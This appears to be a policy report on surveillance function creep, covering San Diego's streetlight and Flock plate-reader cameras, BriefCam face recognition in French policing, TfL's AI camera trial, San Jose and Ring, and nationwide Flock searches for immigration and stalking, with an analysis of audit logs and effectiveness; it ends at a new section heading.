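| Lights with cameras | About 3,200 | 500 |
| Main stated purpose | Energy savings, traffic and parking data | Solving and deterring crime |
| Basis for choosing sites | Value for city planning | Violent crime figures; suggestions from police units, residents and councillors |
| Plate readers | Police rules barred them from 2019 | Built in |
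| Video kept | 5 days | 15 days |

The new system was far more powerful than the one that had caused the controversy, and adopting it reversed the police's own ban on plate readers. But this was an authorised expansion, not function creep, because the police stated the new purpose openly and the council voted on it. At the meetings, some residents asked for the cameras to be used to enforce traffic rules. The police declined, citing a survey in which public support fell when surveillance was used for minor offences.

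Under the impact report, the cameras would have no facial recognition and their microphones would stay off. Police would not place the cameras where they would capture data directly related to immigration buildings, reproductive health centres or places of worship. An officer had to verify any plate match before acting on it, which was the safeguard against misread plates. If police later wanted facial recognition, they would have to go through the public process again.

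Other parts of the report were ambiguous. It said that officers would use the information only after a qualifying crime, such as a homicide or shooting, but the plate readers would also check every passing car against lists of wanted and stolen vehicles and alert the department to matches in real time. The report also said that the cameras would "increase officer accountability" without explaining how this fitted with the limit to qualifying crimes, an ambiguity that later became very important.

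### The vote to end the programme

The ordinance requires a yearly council review, and in 2025 the council renewed the programme. By autumn 2026 support was weakening, partly because of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and fears about Flock's national data-sharing network. Bowen (2026) reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* that a committee had voted against the plate readers on 21 October, but that the full council still had to approve the decision and the mayor could veto it.

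Then it emerged that the police department's Internal Affairs unit had used the plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the unit had used them in six such administrative investigations. The department denied any misuse. A spokesperson said that its authorised uses included investigating specific allegations of officer misconduct as well as crimes.

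The phrase about officer accountability gave the department some support for this. But nobody who had read the promise about qualifying crimes would have expected police to follow a victim's car in a staff inquiry. This is closer to function creep than to insider misuse, such as an officer stalking a former partner, because the department defended it as a legitimate function. Council members Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, who had both voted for the readers in 2025, withdrew their support, as Stephen Whitburn had done in October. The programme's opponents now had enough votes to override a veto, and Mayor Todd Gloria announced that he would not issue one.

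Council President Joe LaCava brought the annual review forward from December to 16 November. The council voted seven to none, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the plate readers. The nearly $12 million contract did not allow the city to separate the cameras from the plate readers (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*), so members then voted on the streetlight policy and rejected it five to two. They renewed dozens of other police surveillance tools. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers.

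In 2023 the ordinance required the police to publish the cameras' purpose, cost and retention period for footage before installing them, whereas in 2016 they had not had to explain themselves to anyone. The yearly review gave opponents a fixed date to raise objections and required council members to vote on the record. It also let the council act partway through a contract, whereas in 2020 the city had depended on the vendor.

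The ordinance did not stop the council from approving a more intrusive system than the one it had just shut down. It also did not prevent the Internal Affairs searches, because the police interpreted the approved uses themselves. It did not require a contract that the city could cancel in part, so council members who wanted to keep the cameras but drop the plate readers could not do so.

The second shutdown went faster than the first. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators winding down the system had lost access. Police kept recordings already saved as evidence, and the city began working with Flock to delete everything else. On 20 November Flock confirmed that it had deactivated and disconnected its services. Ubicquia agreed to take down the cameras free of charge. Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*, reported on 7 December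 that removal had begun and that the cameras would be gone by 1 February. By contrast, all 3,200 first-generation nodes were still waiting for removal when the police proposed their replacements, and about three-quarters had failed because nobody had kept them updated.

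## New functions added to cameras already installed

Police in San Diego began using the streetlight recordings without any new software, because detectives watched the footage themselves. Elsewhere, new software has given existing cameras abilities that nobody considered when the cameras went up. Adding a function to networked cameras may take only a licence for another module, a vendor update, or extra training for the model to recognise one more kind of object, and the cameras look the same from the street afterwards.

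Approval rules often apply to the camera and not to the analysis, so a change of software may trigger no review. Buying the software can also involve little scrutiny. *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three French government inspectorates, describes a state purchasing agency that sells video analysis software through its catalogue, passes on the makers' brochures and leaves the legal checks to the buyers.

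### A face recognition update in the French police

The inspectors were investigating BriefCam, an Israeli company that Canon has owned since 2018. French investigators had more video than they could watch. After a gunman's attacks in 2012, one officer took a year and a half to go through 10,000 hours of footage. Police staff in Seine-et-Marne, near Paris, came across BriefCam's software at a security trade fair, borrowed a copy in 2015 and then bought it. The gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural France, ordered licences in 2017. The software condensed hours of movement into a few minutes and could filter by type of vehicle, colour of clothing or direction of travel. Officers used it on recordings for criminal investigations, never on live video, and thought of it as a "super video recorder".

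In November 2018 BriefCam added face recognition in version 5.3, without specifically telling its users. Officers could load up to 500 photographs and search the footage for those faces. The function was on by default, and only the software's administrator could switch it off. No police unit had asked for it. French law bans such searches unless a specific legal text allows them, and the only such text for criminal investigations covered a separate database of police records. By early 2024, 29 of the two forces' licences (43%) included the function.

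The software's legal status was unsettled even before the update. Both forces bought it without a legal assessment, and the Interior Ministry took eight years to classify it as a tool that requires a magistrate's authorisation in each case. Until then, officers did not request authorisation for BriefCam or mention it in case files, so a defence lawyer could not have learned from the file that software had picked out the images.

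Disclose, an investigative news outlet, made the matter public on 14 November 2023 in *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*. It had obtained internal emails. In one from late 2020, a police official noted that some units had BriefCam but that nobody had declared it to CNIL, the data protection authority, so "it seems preferable not to talk about it". A police source told Disclose that officers were using face recognition without any control. BriefCam's European sales director replied that such clients were confidential and that the company had "very little information on how our tool is used".

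Duthe and colleagues, by contrast, counted 563 declared uses of the software, only one of which involved face recognition. In that case, after the riots of summer 2023, investigators loaded photographs of suspects, some from the police records database. The software found some of these people in street footage, but officers concluded that they had taken no part in the damage and arrested none of them.

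That count is a minimum. BriefCam's audit log deleted entries after 365 days and never recorded which functions an officer had used, so the inspectors had to rely on what officers remembered and were willing to admit, and nobody can now establish the actual number. The claim of active use is no better supported, since it comes from one anonymous source. Actual use was probably low, because robbers often cover their faces, night footage is poor and some of the police computers could not run the function.

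Publicity worked faster than regulation. Both forces suspended BriefCam, and from 1 January 2024, seven weeks after the article, Canon removed face recognition from the software it sold in France. BriefCam announced that customers could move to a version with the function removed from both the interface and the algorithms. CNIL ruled a year after the article, in *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), that the ministry had broken the law by using face recognition once and by failing to block it. It gave the ministry two months to block the function in all its investigative software. According to the ministry, the head of the national police had reminded police units of the ban in February 2023, months before the riots. CNIL wanted a technical barrier, preferably a version without the function, or otherwise an administrator's lock with an automatic warning if anyone reversed it.

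The inspectors called face recognition a false problem and urged the police to start using BriefCam again. Their best example was a violent assault by a man on a scooter. The cameras were too far away to show his face, but his two-coloured T-shirt had a distinctive design. Over the following days, investigators fed hundreds of hours of city video into BriefCam and searched by similarity of appearance. Almost ten days after the attack, the software picked out a man in the same shirt, which led to his arrest. This is good evidence that the tool can solve a crime. It also means that the police could still trace a person through a city with face recognition removed.

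### The same software in French towns

Town police forces also bought BriefCam, in more than a hundred places according to its sales director. The best documented case is Moirans, a small town near Grenoble. In April 2017 the prefect, the state's local representative, authorised 55 cameras at 27 sites. In its tender documents, the town asked the installer only for software to control the cameras and mask parts of the picture. At the end of 2018 the town nevertheless chose to install BriefCam, without taking a formal decision, and it put the software into service in 2019. The camera rules it had adopted that November did not mention automated analysis.

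A resident uncovered this through records requests in 2020 and 2021, which produced minutes of meetings about the system. He and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net then sued, also pointing out that the town had a BriefCam user manual and that a reseller had named the town as a customer. CNIL inspected Moirans in November 2023 and found the software analysing recordings from 38 cameras. The town police used it mainly to investigate dumped rubbish and damaged street furniture, and to read number plates.

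The town argued that face recognition required a separate licence and that it had never activated the modules for live alerts and statistics. In January 2025, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) rejected this defence. The module in use could already filter people by sex, height and clothing, and follow someone from camera to camera by appearance. The town had set no explicit purpose and no safeguards, and the prefect's permit for the cameras did not cover algorithms. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*, the court ordered the town to stop using the software immediately. The order came four and a half years after the first records request.

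CNIL also inspected eight towns that used this kind of software (*Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État*, 2024). It found no use of face recognition. Some towns searched recordings in response to judicial requests, which the law permits under certain conditions, or counted pedestrians and vehicles, which is lawful if the town informs the public properly. Others automatically detected illegal parking, wrong-way driving or gatherings of people, which the law in principle forbids. CNIL put six of the eight towns on notice.

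The state had helped create this market. In 2021 a ministerial instruction on grants for town cameras encouraged experiments with software that detects intrusions, fires or unusual crowd movements. CNIL concluded in July 2022 that only a law could authorise such systems. The ministry then dropped the software from the grant rules, and officials began asking applicants to certify that they did not use it.

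In January 2026, France's highest administrative court ruled that permission to film does not include permission to analyse the footage (Conseil d'État, 2026). The city of Nice wanted software to detect cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the town police. The court held that the law on street cameras does not mention algorithms, and that this omission does not authorise automated analysis. Towns therefore need a specific law for such systems, like the one Parliament passed in 2023 for a trial at large events.

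### Willesden Green station, 2022 to 2023

A London project to prevent injuries became partly a way to catch fare dodgers. In February 2021 the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 presented a video analysis system to a safety group at Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground. TfL chose to test it at Willesden Green, a busy outer station with few staff, whose existing analogue cameras were about 20 years old. *Smart Stations*, an internal TfL review, describes the trial, which ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. TfL's staff began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11.

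| Function | What the software looked for | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd movement | People entering and leaving the station and the ticket gates | Data only |
| Unauthorised access | People on an unused platform or at the platform-end barriers | Alert |
| Safeguarding | People leaning over the platform edge, over the yellow line for 30 seconds, on a bench for 10 minutes, or loitering | Alert |
| Mobility assistance | Wheelchairs, prams, excessive luggage | Alert for wheelchairs only |
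| Crime and anti-social behaviour | Raised arms or aggression, weapons, smoking, vaping, unfolded bikes, e-scooters | Alert |
| Person on track | People or animals on the track | Alert |
| Injured and unwell | People on the floor | Alert |
| Hazards | Wet floors, litter | Alert |
| Unattended items | Bags, animals without a lead | Alert |
| Stranded customers | People unable to get in or out, or stuck at the stairs | Alert |
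| Fare evasion | People climbing over or crawling under gates, following someone through, or walking through an open gate without tapping | Data only |

Some of these functions helped passengers. The station has no step-free access to the trains, so an alert about a wheelchair let staff offer help, as PoliticsHome's *Test tube* explained. TfL also set limits on the system, which blurred every face and stored images for 14 days. TfL ruled out face recognition, sound recording and any use of the system to discipline staff or measure their performance. It consulted unions and updated its data protection impact assessment as the system changed.

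Towards the end of the first six months, the project's steering group extended the trial for another six and added requirements for fare evasion. These included:

- images with unblurred faces;
- a reference number for each incident;
- a way to link incidents involving the same person and mark repeat offenders;
- storage of repeat offenders' images and data beyond 14 days;
- a search tool and an export function.

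At first, the trial produced statistics on fare evasion from footage in which people were blurred. The new requirements described a file on an individual, and PoliticsHome reported that TfL's revenue enforcement team received data on the people the cameras spotted, to help it build cases. Lawyers and privacy staff worked on the project, so the change got more scrutiny than the one in Moirans. But the technology department that ran the trial also chaired the steering group, whose members represented TfL's business areas rather than its passengers.

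WIRED obtained partly redacted TfL documents after the trial and reported that the system had produced more than 44,000 alerts, about 19,000 of which reached staff in real time. The others presumably came from functions that only collected data, such as fare evasion detection. Supervisors could mark an alert as valid, invalid, or valid but needing no action, as when the software detected a staff member in a restricted area. The night shift found so little use for the alerts that it asked TfL to switch off every alert except "person on track" after closing time.

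The system also flagged children following their parents through the gates as possible fare dodgers and could not tell a folding bike from an ordinary one, according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, which relayed WIRED's findings. TfL later had the system adjusted to stop flagging children. The software may well have been right that two people had passed through one opening of the gate, but it was wrong to treat this as evasion, since young children travel free on the Underground. In aggregate statistics, this error slightly inflates the estimate of lost fares. Once the system stores unblurred faces and links incidents, the same error could mark a parent who regularly takes a child to school as a repeat offender.

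TfL stressed in its review that the software "does not make decisions for staff". TfL considered the trial promising enough to continue and in early 2025 was looking for other stations for similar trials, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

### San Jose's road-hazard cameras

San Jose, California, put cameras on city vehicles in December 2023 for the Road Safety Conditions Pilot. The software looks for potholes, rubbish and other hazards so that crews can deal with them before residents complain. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 97% accuracy on potholes.

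The city also wanted the software to find tents and recreational vehicles with people living in them. Governing reported in 2024 that San Jose appeared to be the first city to use the technology for this. The city estimated that it had more than 800 lived-in vehicles. That year the council, at the mayor's urging, agreed to develop policies to ban such vehicles near schools and to create new tow-away zones. These reports could have more serious consequences than pothole reports, because under those policies someone whose vehicle was reported could lose their home.

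In September 2025, after the publicity, lived-in vehicles were still among the project's targets (Dorsey, 2025, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*). The second phase automated the reporting of hazards (StateScoop, *AI now powers street hazard detection in San Jose, Calif*). By November the cameras were on street sweepers, and the city was extending them to parking enforcement vehicles (McMurray, 2025, *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards*).

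San Jose is a weaker example of function creep than the French police case. The project included the search for lived-in vehicles within about a year of its launch, so the city may have planned it from the beginning. The project's name describes only part of what it does, which makes the case more like San Diego's energy-saving lamps than a later change of purpose. The accuracy figure also covers only part of the project, the detection of potholes. Judging whether somebody lives in a vehicle is harder, because a camera on a passing sweeper records only the outside.

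### Ring's dogs and faces

Ring, an Amazon company, sells video doorbells and home security cameras. In 2025 it introduced Search Party, which scans footage from cameras in a neighbourhood for a missing dog and alerts the cameras' owners. According to Biometric Update, Ring says the owners can then decide whether to share anything. FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon's Ring expands AI-powered network to help locate lost dogs* (5 February 2026) reported that Ring had opened the service to people who own none of its devices.

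A second new function, Familiar Faces, scans the faces of people in view and compares them with a list that the owner has saved. Ring began offering it in the United States in December 2025, with alerts such as "Mom at Front Door", according to *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* (Jungco, 2025). Owners choose whether to turn it on, but the people it scans, such as couriers, have no say. Markey (2026), a US senator who had asked Amazon to pause the launch, wrote that the company's reply confirmed this.

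Ring announced these functions itself. The dispute grew after it advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, to an audience of nearly 125 million. Fortune (2026) reported that viewers asked whether the company could use the function to track people, and that many said they would switch it off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that the advertisement previewed a world in which home cameras could find and follow anyone. Soon afterwards, Ring ended its partnership with the license plate reader company Flock, according to DW.

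EFF had already published written replies from Ring (2025) in November. One question was whether Ring could, if police compelled it, identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face. The questioner noted the similarity to Search Party, with humans in place of dogs. Ring's full answer was "No." Ring also said that it did not use face data from Familiar Faces to train its models.

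That answer may be accurate, but it describes the system as of November 2025. Ring has since launched face recognition and already has a search that runs across many households' cameras, so it now has the two features that critics fear it will combine. Ring would still have to decide to combine them, and until it does, Search Party is not function creep.

### What the cases share

In each case, whoever added the function did not have to consult the people who had approved the cameras or lived with them. BriefCam's developers decided for the French police, a town administration acted without a formal decision in Moirans, and a steering group decided at Willesden Green. Except for Ring's, the changes became widely known through a leak to reporters, a resident's records requests, and journalists' requests for documents. CNIL had the power to inspect, but the ministry had not declared the software,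 and when Disclose asked in 2023, CNIL could neither confirm nor deny that the police had it.

These cases cannot show how often function creep happens. They became public through unusual events, such as a police official putting an awkward remark in an email or a company advertising during the Super Bowl. They leave out networks that gained a function without anyone noticing, which makes function creep look rarer, and networks whose owners bought software to count cars and have used it only for that, which makes it look more common. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

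Even the official figures cannot be used to estimate how common function creep is. CNIL put six of eight towns on notice, but it chose towns that were already using such software, and some of their faults concerned poor public information about lawful counting. The count of one face recognition search among 563 uses of BriefCam relies on officers' memories. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of camera networks and compare what each one does now with what was originally approved.

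## New users for the same footage and plate records

A camera network can take on a new purpose without any change to its cameras or software when more people gain access to its records, because new users bring their own reasons for searching. Plate records are especially easy to repurpose because the same query that finds a stolen car can also find the car of an undocumented immigrant or a former girlfriend.

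The clearest example is Flock Safety's American network, which began with car break-ins in one Atlanta neighbourhood. According to Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, an article for CNIL's research lab, founder Garrett Langley reported the break-ins, and police told him they could do nothing without the burglars' plate numbers. In 2017 he and two friends from university fixed a phone to a lamp post to photograph passing cars. They sold the idea to other residential developments and, from 2020, to local police.

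Flock told The Washington Post that by August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month for 140,000 active users (*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, 2026). About 7,000 police departments, roughly 40% of those in the country, have contracts with Flock, according to Chatellier.

### Who can search whose cameras

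Each Flock customer has its own network, and its administrator decides who else may search it. Two documents describe the main options. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) is a statement by Langley, and the Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) is a small Oregon force's review of ten months of search records.

| Setting | Who can search the cameras | What they can search for |
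|---|---|---|
| No sharing | The customer's own staff | Full or partial plates, vehicle descriptions, periods of time |
| One-to-one sharing | Agencies the customer has approved, singly or within a set distance | The same |
| Statewide Lookup | Every agency in the state that has also switched it on | One specific plate |
| National Lookup | Every agency in the country that has also switched it on | One specific, complete plate |

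A force that wants to use the lookups to find a car in another state has to open its own cameras to every other participating force. An administrator can do this by ticking one box. Local detectives benefit immediately, while the burden falls on drivers who will probably never hear about it. Officers don't need a warrant to search. Some searches cover more than 7,000 networks, according to The Texas Tribune's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026).

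Private customers such as shops and residents' associations can pass their records to police but cannot search police records. In 2025, a police department in Washington State had access to the cameras of 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some of them in other states.

Flock keeps two audit logs for each agency. The organisation audit lists searches by the agency's own staff, and the network audit lists every search of the agency's cameras by anyone. An entry gives the user, the agency, the time, the plate, the number of networks searched, and a reason that the user types or picks from a menu. Most of what the public knows about the network comes from these logs, which residents, reporters and researchers have obtained under public records laws.

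### Searches for immigration enforcement

A Washington State law, Keep Washington Working, bars local police from spending their resources on civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) draws on Flock records from 35 of the 48 Washington police agencies that researchers asked. It found that federal immigration agents had accessed local plate records in several ways.

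At least eight Washington agencies shared their camera networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Border Patrol searches also appeared in the logs of at least ten other police departments that had not explicitly given it permission. Agents ran thousands of searches across the state between May and August, and gave "immigration" as the reason for some, drug trafficking or money laundering for others, and often just "investigation". Local officers also searched on behalf of federal colleagues. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Police in other states ran thousands of searches of Washington cameras for similar stated reasons.

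Before the Washington report came out, Langley (2025) had acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that the company had limited pilot projects with Homeland Security Investigations and with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. After the report, Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) replied that the company never shares customers' data without their knowledge or permission and had removed federal agencies from both lookups months earlier.

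Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told Government Technology that they had not known about the Border Patrol's searches until the researchers contacted them. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight departments that had shared directly, so someone in each had presumably accepted a request without understanding what it allowed. Renton's case is harder to explain because its list of sharing partners included no federal or out-of-state agency, and the researchers could not establish whether it had switched on National Lookup. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had enabled nationwide access without telling them, which let federal agencies search the city's records in breach of state law.

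The researchers found only three agencies whose logs showed no immigration-related access, and thought this was probably because those agencies shared data only within the state. But in-state sharing did not always prevent access, since the Border Patrol searched the data of Renton and Prosser, which also listed only in-state partners. One of the three agencies, Kittitas County, did list out-of-state partners, and its log covered only one month.

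Counts of immigration searches based on the reasons users type in are minimums. RANGE's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) examined the log for Spokane County, Washington, from January to 23 June 2025. The Border Patrol made 186 searches, Homeland Security Investigations made 182, and at least 45 out-of-state agencies made more than 1,000 that mentioned immigration. Almost 70,000 other searches gave only "investigation" as the reason and had no case number. Some of those may also have concerned immigration, but the log doesn't show whether they did.

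A year later, the stated reasons looked different. The Texas Tribune analysed about 615,000 searches of the Texas state police's cameras in June 2026 and found only 111 that cited immigration. More than 58,000, or about 9%, cited traffic infractions, including running a stop sign or following another car too closely. The state had paid for nearly 1,200 of these cameras through an authority set up to prevent vehicle crime. Officers may have made fewer immigration searches, or they may have avoided recording that reason after learning that newspapers could report it. The traffic searches have had far less attention than the immigration searches, but they are a plainer example of function creep because they are so numerous and officers openly recorded them as routine work.

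### The Texas search concerning an abortion

On 9 May 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched the national network for a woman's car. The reason recorded in Prosser's log was "had an abortion, search for female." The search covered 83,000 cameras, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Many of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, including Washington.

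Langley called the reporting of the case misleading. He said, as the sheriff had, that relatives feared the woman had been hurt after ending her own pregnancy, that deputies looked for her as a missing person, and that she was never under criminal investigation. She was not charged. 404 Media later reported, in coverage the Washington researchers cited, that law enforcement had considered charges. The Institute for Justice says the deputy acted at the request of the woman's abusive partner.

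The log shows that an officer typed those words and that the search included cameras in Prosser, but not what the deputies intended. Finding missing people is one of the purposes for which Flock offers National Lookup. But even if the sheriff's account is true, police in a state that bans almost all abortions could search cameras in Washington, which protects abortion, without anyone there having to agree.

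### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Washington Post counted at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26 of the 50, investigators said the officer had looked for a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner, or a woman the officer wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice's broader database held 197 incidents in early September 2026, including wrongful stops and other kinds of unauthorised search.

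The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. His former girlfriend had three cameras installed at home and took her car to a mechanic several times to look for a tracker before he texted her that he had used Flock. She told the Post that she did not feel safe turning to the agency he led, and she could not get the search records while the searches were happening. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial. In Menasha, Wisconsin, prosecutors charged an officer who had allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had visited a clinic for an abortion and labelled the searches "welfare". He has pleaded not guilty.

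Such searches are insider misuse rather than function creep unless departments tolerate them, and tolerance can be hard to establish. An officer in Niceville, Florida, fired over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

Flock says that such officers are a small share of its users. The known cases fit that claim, since 46 officers out of 140,000 users is about one in 3,000, but they include only misuse that somebody noticed. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, by the Institute for Justice, lists dozens of cases. Only a few began with an internal investigation, and most came to light after a victim complained. Two people in Milwaukee found nearly 180 searches of their plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects published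 logs. During 2026, more cases in the list came from departments' own audits, including two in Habersham County, Georgia, within two months. The number of known cases is therefore likely to grow as departments start checking for misuse, even if officers' behaviour does not change.

### Pflugerville's 1.6 million searches

Pflugerville, a city of about 68,000 people near Austin, Texas, leased 28 Flock cameras. Its police policy limited access to authorised staff and approved partner agencies, for active criminal investigations. In August 2026, while the city was negotiating to extend the lease, a resident obtained the search logs for 16 February to 15 August through a public records request. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reported that 459 outside agencies made 1,597,918 searches that included the city's cameras over those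 six months, while the city's own police made 5,078.

Only 83 agencies had permission to search Pflugerville's records, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*, and Flock's public page for the city listed 78, all in Texas. A council member said that staff had checked the settings and found them correctly set to block statewide and national sharing, but "the system appears to be doing something else," he wrote in a post quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. A city spokesperson said Flock had told the police about a bug that let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly reports to the police had shown only searches by the city's own officers and approved agencies.

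The city manager had the cameras switched off and covered, and the council voted unanimously on 25 August to end the agreement. The police chief, who still called plate readers a valuable tool, said his department had lost confidence in the vendor.

One lookup goes out to every connected network at once, and each network's log records it as a search. A single query by a detective in Houston can therefore add one entry to the log in Pflugerville and one in every other city the lookup covers. This means the 1.6 million searches in Pflugerville's log are not 1.6 million attempts to find someone there, and adding up the totals of several cities would count the same query many times.

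According to Woodburn's police review, the department's log recorded 3,318,618 searches by 4,734 agencies, including the department itself, between 15 January and 13 November 2025. Only 306 searches covered Woodburn alone, and more than 99% covered at least 310 networks. The log had already recorded 557,284 searches by the end of February, and these could not have found anything in Woodburn's data because the city didn't put up its first camera until 3 March.

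Since August 2025, Flock has let agencies filter the log for searches that returned a result. Woodburn's log for September and October 2025 recorded 605,104 searches, of which 1,902 returned something from its cameras. Woodburn's own officers made 603 of those 1,902, so outsiders made about 1,300 successful searches, or roughly one in 470. If the same rate held in Pflugerville, outsiders would have found a vehicle there about 3,400 times in six months. This is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher, because Pflugerville is next to a large city and many of the agencies were probably in Texas, looking for cars that drive on Texas roads.

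The number of agencies also does not fit well with the explanation that a bug exposed Pflugerville to national searches. Woodburn was open to National Lookup for most of its period, and thousands of agencies appeared in its log. Pflugerville's log had 459, and the out-of-state agencies named in press reports accounted for at least 865 searches, a tiny part of the total. This looks more like statewide access with some leakage to out-of-state agencies, but only Flock's technical records could settle the question.

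The count shows that for at least six months, hundreds of agencies without permission could look up a car in Pflugerville, although the city had apparently set the system to prevent it. Even a search that finds nothing shows that the searcher had access. The count does not show why people searched, how many different drivers they looked for, or how many searches were improper.

Nearby Round Rock also shared its plate data widely, but by choice. Its police chief told the city council in 2025 that the cameras "aren't for tracking folks" (Community Impact, *Round Rock expands license plate reader network with Flock contract*, 2025). By September 2026 the city's 43 readers were recording more than 676,000 vehicles a month, and the department shared the data with 1,453 agencies, over half of them outside Texas (KUT News, *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras*, 2026). Not all of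 these agencies had a written agreement with the department. Pflugerville was one of many places to leave Flock. More than 55 localities left in the year to July 2026, by the American Civil Liberties Union's count, and San Diego's council followed in November.

### Ownership and logs as safeguards

Flock and many police forces respond to these findings partly by arguing that customers own their data and decide who sees it. "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision," Langley wrote. This broadly matches the contract, and several Washington departments had opened their networks themselves. But ownership helps only if the settings work and the owner understands them. In Pflugerville the settings appear to have failed, and in Auburn and Lakewood the police did not know who was searching their data.

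Another argument is that permanent logs make officers accountable. Langley has cited the Braselton case, in which investigators used the logs to examine the chief's searches. He told the Post that misuse is inevitable and that the company's task is to make sure people who misuse the system are caught. The logs are an advantage, since the Washington study, the Spokane count and the Pflugerville figures all depend on them. Langley notes that most jurisdictions do not require such logs.

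But a log deters misuse only if someone reads it, and many agencies did not read theirs. Sedro-Woolley, Washington, refused the researchers' request, saying it had never run either report and so had no records to release. Large logs are also hard to review. Woodburn's had more than three million rows, too many for a spreadsheet, so the reviewers had to load it into a database. About 22% of the reasons in it were blank or at most three characters long, such as "inv" or a single full stop. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons entered for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

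Much of the scrutiny of these searches has come from outsiders, and it has not always been welcome. Van Pelt reported in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, an article on the campaigning site Have I Been Flocked, that a Flock executive had advised police customers to suspend national sharing temporarily after records requests exposed their searches, and had promised better redaction tools. Flock has since announced that officers will need a case number for every search, among other changes.

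### Do the records solve crimes?

The strongest argument for sharing is that it catches dangerous people. In 2026, three suspects allegedly went on a shooting spree across Austin, which had ended its own Flock contract the year before. Cameras belonging to police in nearby Manor helped find them. Woodburn's review describes a man who drove over his former girlfriend and evaded arrest for six months, until a Flock camera alerted officers to his car.

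Langley's broader claims are less certain. He told Forbes that Flock helps solve an estimated million crimes a year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Embraces AI-Powered License Plate Cameras Amid Rising Scrutiny*. In an April 2026 talk, he said Flock had helped support more than a million criminal investigations. That is a much weaker claim, because an officer can run a plate in an investigation and learn nothing. San Diego's officials blurred the same distinction when they reported requests for streetlight video as solved crimes.

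Woodburn's review is more useful because staff read the police reports behind each search. In the eight months officers had access, the department opened 1,910 investigations.

| Woodburn investigations, 3 March to 11 November 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All investigations | 1,910 |
| Officers searched Flock | 354 |
| Reports stated what Flock contributed | 115 |
| Flock contributed something | 81 |
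| A Flock search led directly to an arrest | 16 |

The review reports that Flock contributed in 70% of cases, but this counts only cases with a documented outcome (81 of 115). Flock contributed to 23% of all the investigations in which officers used it, and to about 4% of all investigations. The reviewers presumed that it had probably not helped when the report didn't mention an outcome. The 16 arrests and nine recovered vehicles are real benefits for a small city, and a complete network might have done better, since the cameras were still going up for most of the period. In September and October, with nearly all of them in place, officers used Flock in 24% of investigations, and it contributed to 30 of 445, or about 7%.

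It is unclear whether the cameras reduce crime. Woodburn reported 581 felonies from March to October, down from 693 in the same months of 2024, but the department said it did not know whether Flock was responsible. It had only one working camera until late May, and it made no comparison with similar towns. Flock's website advertises a study with the headline that vehicle thefts fell 11% after its cameras went live. That drop is evidence for the cameras only if thefts fell by less in comparable places without them. The Washington researchers describe the evidence on effectiveness as disputed, citing three outside studies against one by Flock's own representatives, which found the system very effective.

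None of these figures separately measures the value of sharing, which turns a local tool into a national one. Most of Woodburn's successes came from its own cameras or from help nearby. The clearest exception was a fatal hit-and-run in which a reader in Idaho detected the car, and investigators later found it on the suspect's property in Minnesota. An agency could have obtained that record by requesting it with a case number and a named suspect vehicle, without leaving its own cameras open to thousands of others. Such a request takes longer, and the delay could matter in a kidnapping. Police would need to show how often it does, but neither Flock's totals nor Woodburn's review counts those cases.

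## How errors accumulate

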